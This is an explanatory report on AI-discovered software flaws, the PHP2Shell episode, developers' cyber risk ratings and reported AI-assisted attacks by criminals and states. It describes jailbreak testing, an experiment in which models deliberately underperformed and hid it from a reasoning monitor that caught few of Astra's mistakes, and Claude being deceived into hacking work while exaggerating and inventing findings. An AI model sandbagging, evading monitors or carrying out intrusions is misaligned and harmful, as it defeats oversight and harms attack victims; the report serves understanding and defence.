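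Mythos Preview scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 flaws, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical. Build Fast with AI's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a secondary account of Anthropic's results, reports that outside security firms checked 1,752 findings and confirmed 90.6% as real. If the firms chose those findings at random, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, and nearly 21,000 of the 23,019 flaws are real. If they started with the clearest cases, the overall rate could be lower.

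Few of these flaws had been confirmed as fixed by then. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 projects and had confirmation of 97 fixes. That is 6% of the flaws it had reported and 0.4% of those the model had flagged. The count seems to leave out repairs that partners made to their own products, because Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. The programme was less than two months old, and Anthropic said that progress was now limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and fix what the model found, so the low share does not mean that the other reports were wrong.

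OpenAI's claims for GPT-6 Astra are harder to check. On 1 September OpenAI reported that Astra had found and used two zero-days during the test on recent V8 flaws, and that it was still disclosing them to the maintainers. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits. OpenAI named neither product and gave no identifiers. It has good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, which would help attackers, but for now outsiders have to rely on the company's account. Irregular's tests offer some support, because Astra also found and exploited zero-days during those tests.

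| Flaws | Announced | Confirmed by outsiders | Known fixes when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, SQLite, 2024 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mythos Preview, Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, open-source scan | 23,019 | About 1,590 of 1,752 checked | 97 |
| GPT-6 Astra, zero-days in the V8 test | 2 | None named | None named |

Most outsiders could not repeat the Glasswing search in spring because they had no access to Mythos Preview. They could check individual flaws after a fix came out, but not how often the model had been wrong or how much help it had needed. Flaws that several teams find separately, using models available to anyone, are better evidence on this point.

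### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The clearest example is in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. On 21 October its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in.

An outside audit had drawn attention to one of the flaws in 2024, but nobody knew how to use it to take over a server, and every possible fix risked breaking other software. The PHP Foundation, the small non-profit that supports the language, admitted that work on a repair "stall[ed] and restart[ed] repeatedly over months", in a statement quoted in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported the danger after an OpenAI-funded audit with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the repair became the foundation's top priority.

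Google's security team Wiz found both flaws independently some weeks later, with help from Google's and OpenAI's models. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits also found them in audits, according to Greig. These discoveries strongly confirm the flaws, but they also suggest that attackers with the same public models could have found them. Poireault (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* that Amazon detected an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before they were disclosed. Whoever was behind the attempt may have discovered the flaws independently or stolen the details.

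OpenAI and Calif differ on how much credit AI deserves. OpenAI presented the discovery as proof that AI can catch such flaws before criminals do. According to Constantin (2026), Calif was more measured in *PHP2Shell*. It said it had used only generally available models and no special tools, and that its staff's knowledge of the language's history had contributed more than the AI did. In its view, nobody can yet find every flaw in a program just by giving a model simple instructions. It also credited another researcher with first discovering the vulnerability and developing an exploit. The case therefore shows what specialists can do with AI, but not what a beginner could do with the same model.

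OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of coordination among maintainers, researchers and security providers. The work stayed secret until shortly before the release, when rumours appeared on social media on 19 October and Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit, which kept circulating after the firm deleted it. The PHP Foundation brought the release forward by a day. According to the foundation, the software distributor Chainguard published the fix for its own users before the release was ready. The foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix while everyone else waited. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's requests for comment.

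Many organisations did not wait either. The NCSC and its European Union counterpart advised them to take systems offline, and hundreds of websites went down on 21 October. Banks in Japan had also gone offline by the next day. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* that the internet company Cloudflare had by then counted millions of attempted attacks, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked.

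The first confirmed successful attacks were on decoys, deliberately vulnerable servers that researchers set up to attract attackers. As of 26 October, nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. At about the same time, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria judged that none of the publicly available exploits worked. Sanabria wrote that Calif and Trail of Bits apparently had working exploits but had not released them.

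On 29 October the security firm Dream reported that attackers had already compromised 24 firewalls, devices that guard the edge of a network, mostly on 23 and 24 October. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, relayed Dream's account of a suspected Chinese attacker who had drawn up a list of 240 targets. The attacker only left a way to return in 22 of the firewalls, but went further in the other two, which appeared to belong to a network affiliated with the US government. This is one firm's account, and CISA declined to comment on it.

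Even if Dream is right, 24 break-ins are far from mass exploitation. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* that more than 22.6 million exposed systems were potentially affected, and that attackers had taken over Palo Alto Networks firewalls but no site built with WordPress, the publishing software. The known victims are about one in a million of those systems, though others may have gone undetected.

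Counts of attempts are a poor guide to this danger. The security firm GreyNoise recorded 209,276 attempts on its decoys by 28 October, of which only two succeeded, or roughly one in 100,000 (*PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, 2026). Both successes came from the same address, less than two hours apart. Most of the other attackers were probably using exploits that did not work, so the count measures how many people were interested rather than the danger from the few who had a working exploit.

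Arghire (2026) reports in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that researchers disclosed another related flaw in late November. In December people in the industry were still arguing about whether they had overreacted, a question Irei (2026) poses in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. The lack of mass attacks can't settle this, because the early fixes and shutdowns may have prevented them. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, the journalist Zack Whittaker (2026) gives much of the credit to the secrecy before the release, but he also thinks defenders were lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit.

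### From a flaw to damage

Three more steps have to follow the discovery of a flaw before it harms anyone, and the PHP case shows how far apart these steps can be. News reports often treat the discovery itself as an attack.

| Step | What it takes | What happened with PHP |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | Recognising a mistake in the code | An audit flagged one flaw in 2024, and several teams found both in 2026 |
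| Build a working exploit | Making the mistake produce a useful result reliably | Calif succeeded, while most public attempts apparently failed |
| Use it against a victim | Reaching a vulnerable system that the exploit fits | Dream reported 24 compromised firewalls |
| Do damage | Finding something valuable before defenders respond | Dream reported stolen logins and keys at one target |

For two years, nobody knew how to use one of the PHP flaws to take over a server. Even a working exploit does not work on every system. The attacker Dream described had tailored one to a particular kind of firewall and still needed a separate flaw to gain full control of the device.

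The Glasswing totals are evidence about the first step, finding flaws. A real flaw may be impossible to exploit, or may be in a part of a program that attackers cannot reach, so the 23,019 findings are not necessarily all ways to break in. Models have also tended to be better at triggering flaws than at exploiting them, as in the first ExploitBench results. Astra's results suggest that this gap is narrowing, which would make a count of flaws a better guide to what attackers could do, though it would still not show what attacks had taken place.

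Dream found signs that the attacker had used Chinese AI models and installed Claude Code. AI therefore probably played some part, but these signs do not establish that a model wrote the exploit or that the attack would have failed without AI.

Some of the clearest disruption in October involved no break-in. Organisations switched off their websites in case they were attacked, and their customers lost services. A flaw can therefore cause harm even if nobody exploits it, but that harm should be counted separately from stolen data or ransom payments.

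### When a discovery helps defenders

Attackers and defenders need the same skill to find a flaw, but an attacker keeps the flaw secret so that it stays unfixed, while a defender reports it so that the maintainers can fix it. Every machine that installs the fix is then safe from that flaw, even if an attacker had found it first. Mozilla's 271 fixes made Firefox safer, although a criminal with the same model could have found the same flaws and kept them secret. AI-found flaws are therefore evidence that models have become more capable, but a high count of them is not evidence that attacks have increased.

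Defenders can also benefit from a working exploit. In 2024 PHP's maintainers suspected a weakness but could not agree on which of several risky repairs to make. They stopped hesitating once the reports of August 2026 showed its full impact. A researcher who shows an exploit only to maintainers can also help them decide which of many reports to deal with first.

These benefits come only once the flaws are fixed. In May, about 1,500 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers had no confirmed fix. As an illustration, if an attacker had a 1% chance of independently finding each one before it was fixed, the attacker would find about 15. The real percentage is unknown, but the PHP flaws turned up in several separate audits within about two months, so others may soon find the flaws that one AI-assisted team finds.

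Publishing a fix also makes machines without it easier to attack, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. The October fixes for PHP covered only versions 8.2 and later, so many machines may be left without them. In an analysis that Greig cited, VirusTotal identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them used versions too old to receive fixes, and only 85,000 had been running the latest releases. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never get a fix.

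The shortage of people to fix flaws may matter more than the number of flaws found. Whittaker reports that the PHP Foundation told Reuters bug reports were rising while the number of contributors stayed about the same. Whether discovery favours defenders in the long run depends partly on whether AI can speed up repairs as much as it has sped up the search. Until it does, lists of reported but unfixed flaws will keep growing, and a leak like the one in October could expose many of them at once.

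## How developers turn test results into risk ratings

Companies need more than test scores and newly found flaws to decide whether a model is safe to release. Many AI developers therefore set capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of ability that trigger extra protections. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies published safety frameworks, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) of the organisation SaferAI. They add that new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold the companies accountable.

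OpenAI's two cyber levels, High and Critical, come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A hardened system is one with extra protections against attack.

| Level | What the model can do | What the framework requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, including by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Security controls, plus safeguards against misuse before release |
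| Critical | Develops working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human intervention, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a general goal | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards and security controls |

The definitions don't quantify "many" or "reasonably hardened", and the boundary between High and Critical is unclear. In its December 2025 notice, OpenAI described a High model as one that could develop zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, which sounds much like Critical. The main remaining differences are how many systems the model can compromise and how much human help it needs.

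Both levels concern only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A ransomware attack on one hospital does far less damage than that, so a model rated below High may still be useful to criminals.

The cyber levels also differ from the biological ones in that they don't mention novices. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. A Critical rating in cyber is therefore not evidence that beginners can now carry out attacks. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which relates the company's practices to Californian and European law, counts lower barriers to entry as part of the cyber risk.

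Other developers assess cyber risk differently. In 2025 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no formal threshold for it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a single level for cyber uplift, which a model reached if its help with high-impact attacks would add expected harm on a severe scale. Neither policy had an exact counterpart to Critical, so ratings from different companies are hard to compare.

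### How OpenAI reaches a rating

OpenAI first runs automated tests, each of which can have an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have crossed a capability threshold. Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for deeper research, such as tests by human experts. It then recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. A board committee oversees the leadership's decisions.

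The framework bases ratings on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so no single score decides them. Outsiders can follow that judgement more easily in biology than in cyber-security. For example, OpenAI published a threshold of 54% for one test on correcting laboratory procedures, and reported that Astra scored 41%. It published many cyber-security scores but no such thresholds, so readers cannot tell what result would have led to a lower rating.

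### The Astra decision

OpenAI released its first model treated as High for cyber-security in February 2026. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The announcement cited expert assessments and tests from the previous few days, but gave no scores. This precautionary statement was weaker than saying that Astra had reached that level.

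OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 18 August, it had resumed some of that work, but its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August and announced on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first statement.

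OpenAI's evidence included the V8 tests, Irregular's assessment and a new internal test called Sandbox Bench, which had 22 challenges modelled on software the company uses internally. Astra solved ten and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one.

The most direct evidence came from attacks on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code, common research tools and a goal, and let it run up to 64 agents at once. They supervised but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra had a working browser exploit after 29 hours, but the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit, which took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took no more than 12 hours.

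These results are impressive, but whether they meet the definition is debatable. The published successes against hardened products cover one browser and one operating system, which may not amount to the "many" that the definition requires. Irregular found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI repeated the framework's full definition when it announced the rating, but its opening summary was looser, saying that Astra can work "without a person guiding each step", whereas the definition requires it to work "without human intervention". The rating is reasonable, but a stricter reader could have waited for successes against more products.

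In December AISI concluded that its results on Zero Energy supported the Critical rating. These results complement OpenAI's published evidence, most of which concerned zero-day exploits, because they mainly concern the second half of the definition, attacks on hardened targets from a general goal. However, AISI's evidence came from a single undefended network and was produced three months after the release, too late to influence the decision.

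### Ability without safeguards

A rating describes what someone could do with the model if it had no safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should use a version that almost never refuses, give it the best tools available, and treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The rating doesn't measure how many criminals want to use the model, how many attacks they will attempt or how well their victims are protected.

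Astra's Critical rating also does not describe the version that customers get. In a test of writing demonstration exploits, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks with its standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a setting for vetted defenders, but the rating is the same for both. Much of the protection therefore depends on who can obtain Daybreak Blue, and OpenAI's list of threats includes criminals who take over a trusted user's account.

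Before releasing a Critical model, OpenAI must separately judge that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The figure it publicised most comes from its cyber jailbreak test. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get a model to do what it would normally refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests (95% confidence interval 88.4–94.4%), and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% (53.9–64.1%). The intervals are far apart, so chance does not explain the difference.

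The test's design helps explain this, though. OpenAI generated the prompts using AI attackers instructed to defeat its earlier models, so it expected those models to do badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training, which makes the test fairer. But the test understates how well protected the customer versions are, because it leaves out the separate systems that monitor conversations and block harmful answers.

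A refusal rate of 91.5% means that about one prompt in twelve succeeded. If an attacker tried 20 different prompts and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would work 83% of the time. Against Sol, three or four prompts would give a similar chance. On these assumptions, an attacker would need about six times as many prompts against Astra as against Sol, which would hinder attacks but not stop them. Real attempts are not independent, however, because a prompt may fail for the same reason as the one before it. Repeated attempts may also lead OpenAI to restrict or ban the account.

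OpenAI also hired four private firms to look for jailbreaks in the model and its safeguards together. The firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria, which required a jailbreak to unlock forbidden help without making the model much less capable. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company says it has added countermeasures. It thinks any model of this kind probably has some widely usable jailbreaks, and it aims to make them hard to find.

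OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring became harder at the same time. In one experiment, OpenAI told models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing it on purpose. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. This result makes a low rating for a later model less reassuring, because a model that hid its ability could end up with fewer safeguards than it needs. The result does not cast doubt on Astra's cyber rating, which is already the highest available.

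### Who can check

The people who assess a model differ in what they can see and in who controls publication.

| Who | What they can see | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model with and without safeguards, its reasoning and internal records | What OpenAI chooses to release, with redactions |
| Irregular, which has contracts with OpenAI | Astra, run on Irregular's own challenges | Irregular's report and OpenAI's summary |
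| Four private jailbreak-testing firms | A test version that shows which safeguard blocked a request | OpenAI's summary |
| AISI, a government body | Astra with safeguards switched off | AISI's own reports, and a summary by OpenAI |
| Assessors working inside OpenAI since November | Internal systems, within an agreed scope | Their own findings, which OpenAI can redact or ask them to delay |
| Everyone else | The public version and published reports | Whatever they find |

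People without special access can test whether the public version refuses a request, but they cannot measure what the model could do without safeguards. Even AISI had little time for testing before the September release. It examined how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning, but did not complete its tests of Astra as an agent. In long simulated attacks, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing, which would weaken any monitoring that relied on them.

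GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, says in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that most outside evaluators have tested models through external interfaces. Such tests can show what a model does but reveal little about how its developer uses and controls it internally. GovAI recommends giving evaluators access similar to that of employees, with continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every three months.

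On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to examine alignment (whether models behave as intended), safeguards and monitoring, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the pilot fell short of Altman's pledge, but called the partners credible and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to run it.

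### Companies that grade themselves

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran most of the tests, interpreted the results and decided that its own safeguards were good enough. In its framework, OpenAI commits to outside tests of a model's abilities only if it thinks a release warrants them and they are "available and feasible". The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. In that case OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

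The rule about halting development shows why this matters. The April 2025 framework contains no standard for Critical safeguards. OpenAI said in it that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. When Astra came close, OpenAI paused much of its work on the model but continued some under stricter controls. It could argue that those controls served as the missing standard. But the full report on Astra's safeguards is internal, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI met its own condition. On 28 September, after the release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for the safety documents it believes developers should need before continuing such training.

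Outsiders also tested Astra and broadly agreed with OpenAI, which is the best reply to the charge that the company grades itself. Irregular built its own challenges, AISI built its own network, and both found a large improvement over Sol. OpenAI also gave Astra its highest rating, even though this caused delays. A company that wanted only to avoid its own rules would have chosen a lower rating.

This reply is convincing about Astra's abilities but much less so about its safeguards, because the public evidence that they were good enough for release comes mostly from OpenAI, including its summary of the four firms' work. Outside tests also can't settle where the threshold should be. AISI can report that a model broke into a hardened network, but OpenAI decides how many such successes warrant a Critical rating and what must happen next.

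OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release. Earlier tests would solve the problem of AISI's verdict not arriving until December. They would matter most for a model that its developer rates just below a threshold, because OpenAI's present framework would allow the company to release such a model without the extra safeguards and without asking outsiders to test it.

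## Reported attacks in which criminals and states used AI

Outsiders learn how attackers have used AI by relying on published accounts from investigators who catch an attack in progress or study the damage afterwards. Each account depends on the investigators' judgement of whether the attackers used AI at all and how much of the work it did.

### How investigators tell that AI took part

AI developers have the most direct evidence, because they can read the requests that attackers send to their models. But they see the attack only from the attacker's side. If an AI agent's output includes a supposedly stolen password, the developer still has to find out whether it worked.

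Security firms usually start their investigations from the victim's network or from a server that the attacker left unprotected. One clue that a model was used is tidy comments explaining the code, which models tend to write and criminals rarely do. The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described malware, aimed at Ukrainian organisations, in which comments marked the blocks of code that did nothing. Google's analysts thought the attackers had probably asked a model for filler to disguise the program's purpose. Such comments are good evidence that a model helped write the code, but not of who or what ran it.

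Speed is a weaker sign of an AI agent than responding to an error message by trying something else. Nobody can type several commands a second, but ordinary scripts have run them that fast for decades. *FBI details ARTEX indicators and AI defense advice* (Ferris, 2026) reports that the FBI's latest notice on AI-driven attacks lists behavioural signs and 102 internet addresses. Organisations can look for both in their own records.

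An attacker's own server can be better evidence than either, because it may hold both the AI agent and the stolen data. Finding them together still doesn't prove that the agent stole the data.

Government agencies draw on all these sources and on reports from victims. They hear of cases that never become public, but some of what they publish comes from security firms.

### Anthropic's report of November 2025

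Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The company spent ten days tracing the operation, banned the accounts it found, and notified the authorities and affected organisations.

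Anthropic confirmed only "a handful of successful intrusions". If that means three to five, the attackers got into between one in ten and one in six of their targets.

The attackers chose the targets and deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude then searched the networks for weaknesses, wrote exploits, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its likely value to spies. The attackers themselves decided whether to attack a weakness Claude had found, whether to use stolen passwords to move deeper into a network, and which data to take. People were still directing the attack, though much less closely than in a case Anthropic had identified that June.

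Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the "tactical" work, based on the pace and volume of the requests and on patterns of activity. At the peak, the group made thousands of requests, several per second, too fast for a person to have written each one. Claude also read far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a human reader.

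Security researchers soon objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check this account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, said the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other organisations can search their networks for. Anthropic also named no victims and published no evidence for the link to China. Beaumont thought existing defences would detect the off-the-shelf tools the attackers had used. Dan Tentler, who runs the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else.

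Anthropic corrected one error in its public summary, which first said the attack made thousands of requests per second. A day later, the company changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The report only partly addresses the missing evidence, by stating that Anthropic shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations. The public cannot check the account, though those recipients may be able to.

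The percentage is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not say what it was a percentage of. Two examples in its report allow a rough estimate of Claude's share of the working time. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. Claude therefore did between 86% and 99% of the work by time, and its share of the commands was probably higher. But it made almost none of the decisions about whether to go ahead, because people chose the targets and approved each major step, so an operation that was 90% automated by one measure could still depend on people to continue.

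Some of Claude's work was useless. It often exaggerated its findings and occasionally invented data, for example by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check everything, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. If Claude's share of the work is measured by time or commands, it includes this wasted effort and overstates Claude's contribution to the result.

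The criticisms cast more doubt on Anthropic's numbers than on its main finding. A developer can hardly be mistaken about whether its own model received thousands of requests to break into networks, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent a case in which its safeguards failed at first. It is much less certain how much the attackers gained from Claude. They were well resourced, relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, and might have broken into the same few organisations without AI, though perhaps more slowly.

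Some of this caution disappeared as the story spread. Anthropic had described an attack "largely executed without human intervention", but Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* said the company had claimed the first "fully automated" attack, although it also gave the 80–90% figure.

### Google's reports, from November 2025 to November 2026

Google has announced more than one turning point in attackers' use of AI. About a week before Anthropic's report, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) declared "a new operational phase of AI abuse" because attackers had begun to use malicious software that used AI to change its behaviour while running. The next edition, the February *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), was more restrained and reported that AI had made attackers more productive at scouting targets, deceiving people and writing malicious software.

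On 11 May 2026 Google reported that, for the first time, it had found criminals with a zero-day exploit that it believed they had developed with AI. The exploit let someone who already had a valid password get past the second login check in a popular tool for managing computer systems. The criminals planned to use it against many victims at once, but Google alerted the software's maker and thought this "may have prevented" the attacks.

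Google did not believe that the criminals had used its own model, Gemini, so it had no record of their requests. It had "high confidence" that they had used some model because the code contained textbook-style explanations and a made-up severity score for the flaw. The score is a good clue that a model wrote the script, since a criminal has little reason to add one. Google also concluded that AI had helped to discover the flaw, but the score does not establish this, because a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the exploit. Google's best argument that AI helped with the discovery is that the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, a type that models are good at spotting and older search tools tend to miss.

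By September, Google was describing agents that could work with much less supervision. One criminal took over an organisation's cloud computing account and built a system of agents that stole thousands of credentials (passwords, keys and other means of access) from third parties, CyberInsider reported. The criminal built and launched the system in less than six hours, and the agents dealt with errors by themselves. On another attacker's unprotected server, Google found a system managing more than 23,800 stolen credentials and other secrets. A Chinese-linked espionage group tried to build an attacking agent but never got past the development stage. Google said it had not yet seen anyone automate the whole process of discovering zero-days and exploiting them on real targets.

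Ten weeks later, Google published *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reported that Google's analysts believed they had found the first attack that AI had run from start to finish without human involvement. The evidence came from another exposed server, which held a system that Google called exploit_agent. The system studies newly published fixes, works out which flaws they repair and attacks machines that have not installed them. The server also held stolen data, and the operator seemed particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, according to *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026). Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had broken into.

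Exploit_agent attacks known vulnerabilities and does not have to discover zero-days, so this is not quite the ability that Google had found missing in September. It mainly threatens organisations that are slow to install fixes. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, similarly said that most attackers were "still going after known, unfixed issues", but much faster and on a larger scale.

Showing that software can run unattended is also easier than showing that it did so during a particular attack. Besides exploit_agent, the server held separate scripts for exploring networks and guessing passwords, which a person could have used. Records showing that each command came from the system would prove that it ran the attack unattended, but the presence of a stolen file on the same server does not prove this.

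Google was more careful about saying who was responsible. It relied on Russian-language comments in the code but named no group or state. Such comments indicate what language the code's author used, but attackers copy one another's code and can plant misleading comments.

Anthropic and Google can both be right that they found the first attack of its kind, because Anthropic reported one with little human involvement and Google reported one with none. Axios reported in late 2025 that security experts expected fully autonomous attacks in 12 to 18 months. Google announced one 12 months later, so if Google is right, the experts' forecasts were fairly accurate.

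### Artex and the attack on the European Commission

Most of the attacks reported this autumn involve Artex, a tool that connects almost any language model to hacking software so that the model can work as an agent. A Chinese security engineer released it in the summer for penetration testing. Greig (2026) reported in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that after attackers adopted it, the engineer denied responsibility for their crimes and took down the public copy. Copies and a commercial version are still available.

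On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals and states were using Artex against governments, banks, hospitals and other organisations around the world. Some attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, meaning an administrator's powers, in under three hours. The FBI's text, which Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted, describes two large cases:

- Attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.
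- Attackers compromised a backup service run by ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers, and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems.

The second figure counts attempts, and the FBI did not say how many succeeded. Microsoft has attributed the ConnectWise attack to Chinese state-backed hackers. The FBI's footnotes indicate that it took both the three-hour figure and the South Korean total from other sources. The alert therefore suggests that the FBI finds these reports credible, but not necessarily that it investigated them separately.

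Amazon published its own findings on the same day. It had seen several Chinese-linked groups use Artex, including one that stole credentials for AI services on a large scale and used them to pay for further theft. Another campaign used live deepfakes (AI-generated video of a person) to try to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, said such tools had moved from experiments to sustained operations with "minimal human intervention". Google has also found thefts of AI access, and Matthews reported that the worst-affected victims were left with bills of up to $1 million. This harm would not exist without AI, although the thieves may have stolen the access by ordinary means.

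The FBI says Artex allows people with "minimal technical expertise" to run complex attacks. That may be true, but the attackers investigators have described most fully include state-backed groups, which already had skilled staff. Amazon found that small groups can now run several campaigns at once, which is better evidence that AI increases the scale of attacks than that it turns beginners into hackers.

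The FBI found mostly Chinese models on the servers that attackers controlled, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek with few visible safeguards. This fits Lehane's August prediction that people would use open models for persistent attacks, but DeepSeek also offers its models through an online service, so attackers who use them are not necessarily running them privately. Martin reported that the NCSC attributes the low cost of recent attacks to "cheap, capable open models" and to illegal resellers of access to commercial models.

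The security firm Censys found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed to the internet. This figure doesn't show how many attacks took place, because some panels probably belong to legitimate testers and one panel can run many attacks or none. The FBI published its warning during a series of failures at Microsoft, American banks and the US aviation authority, but officials linked none of these failures to Artex, according to *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026).

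The most prominent attack linked to Artex was on the European Commission, the European Union's executive, although the Commission has not confirmed that the attackers used Artex. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, acknowledged the attack on 19 November, four weeks after the Commission first detected it. "Indeed we can confirm that this was done with AI tools," he said, according to Associated Press' *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026). It was the first time the EU had reported such an attack. Regnier did not name the tool or the attackers. An EU official told Politico that CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cyber-security service, had identified Artex, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026). CERT-EU had published a warning about Artex on 4 November, which is consistent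 with the official's account but does not confirm it.

Martin (2026) reported in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* that Regnier called the incident an "AI-generated cyber campaign". The phrase could mean that AI ran the attack alone or that it only helped to find a weakness. Regnier's only comment on what such tools do was that people can use them "to detect vulnerabilities".

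The harm is also uncertain. Politico reported that the attack disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days. Regnier declined to confirm this, and the Commission said it had taken several services offline itself as a precaution. It found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff as a whole and knew of no ransom demand. That does not rule out a smaller breach, and the Commission said it had notified "affected individuals".

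### The best-documented cases

| Date | Reported by | AI's share of the work | Victims | Confirmed harm | Checked by others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Anthropic | 80–90%, by its own estimate | About 30 targets, unnamed | A handful of break-ins, with some data stolen | Not publicly |
| Spring 2026 | Google, through CyberInsider | Most of the scanning and theft; no figure | One cloud customer and many third parties | Thousands of stolen credentials | Not publicly |
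| May 2026 | Google | Helped to find a flaw and write an exploit; no figure | None known | None | Google worked with the software's maker, but AI's role is Google's inference |
| By November 2026 | FBI, reprinted in Hays Post | Artex took part; no figure | South Korean financial institutions | Data on about 67,000 people stolen | Yes, since the FBI cites other reports |
| By November 2026 | Microsoft and the FBI, through Greig | Artex took part; no figure | ConnectWise and its backup customers | A compromised service; unknown number of further break-ins | Yes, both link it to Artex |
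| October 2026 | European Commission, through Associated Press | Unknown | European Commission | Several services offline | An unnamed official named Artex |
| November 2026 | Google, through Otto | All of it, by Google's account | French websites, number undisclosed | Stolen data | Not publicly |

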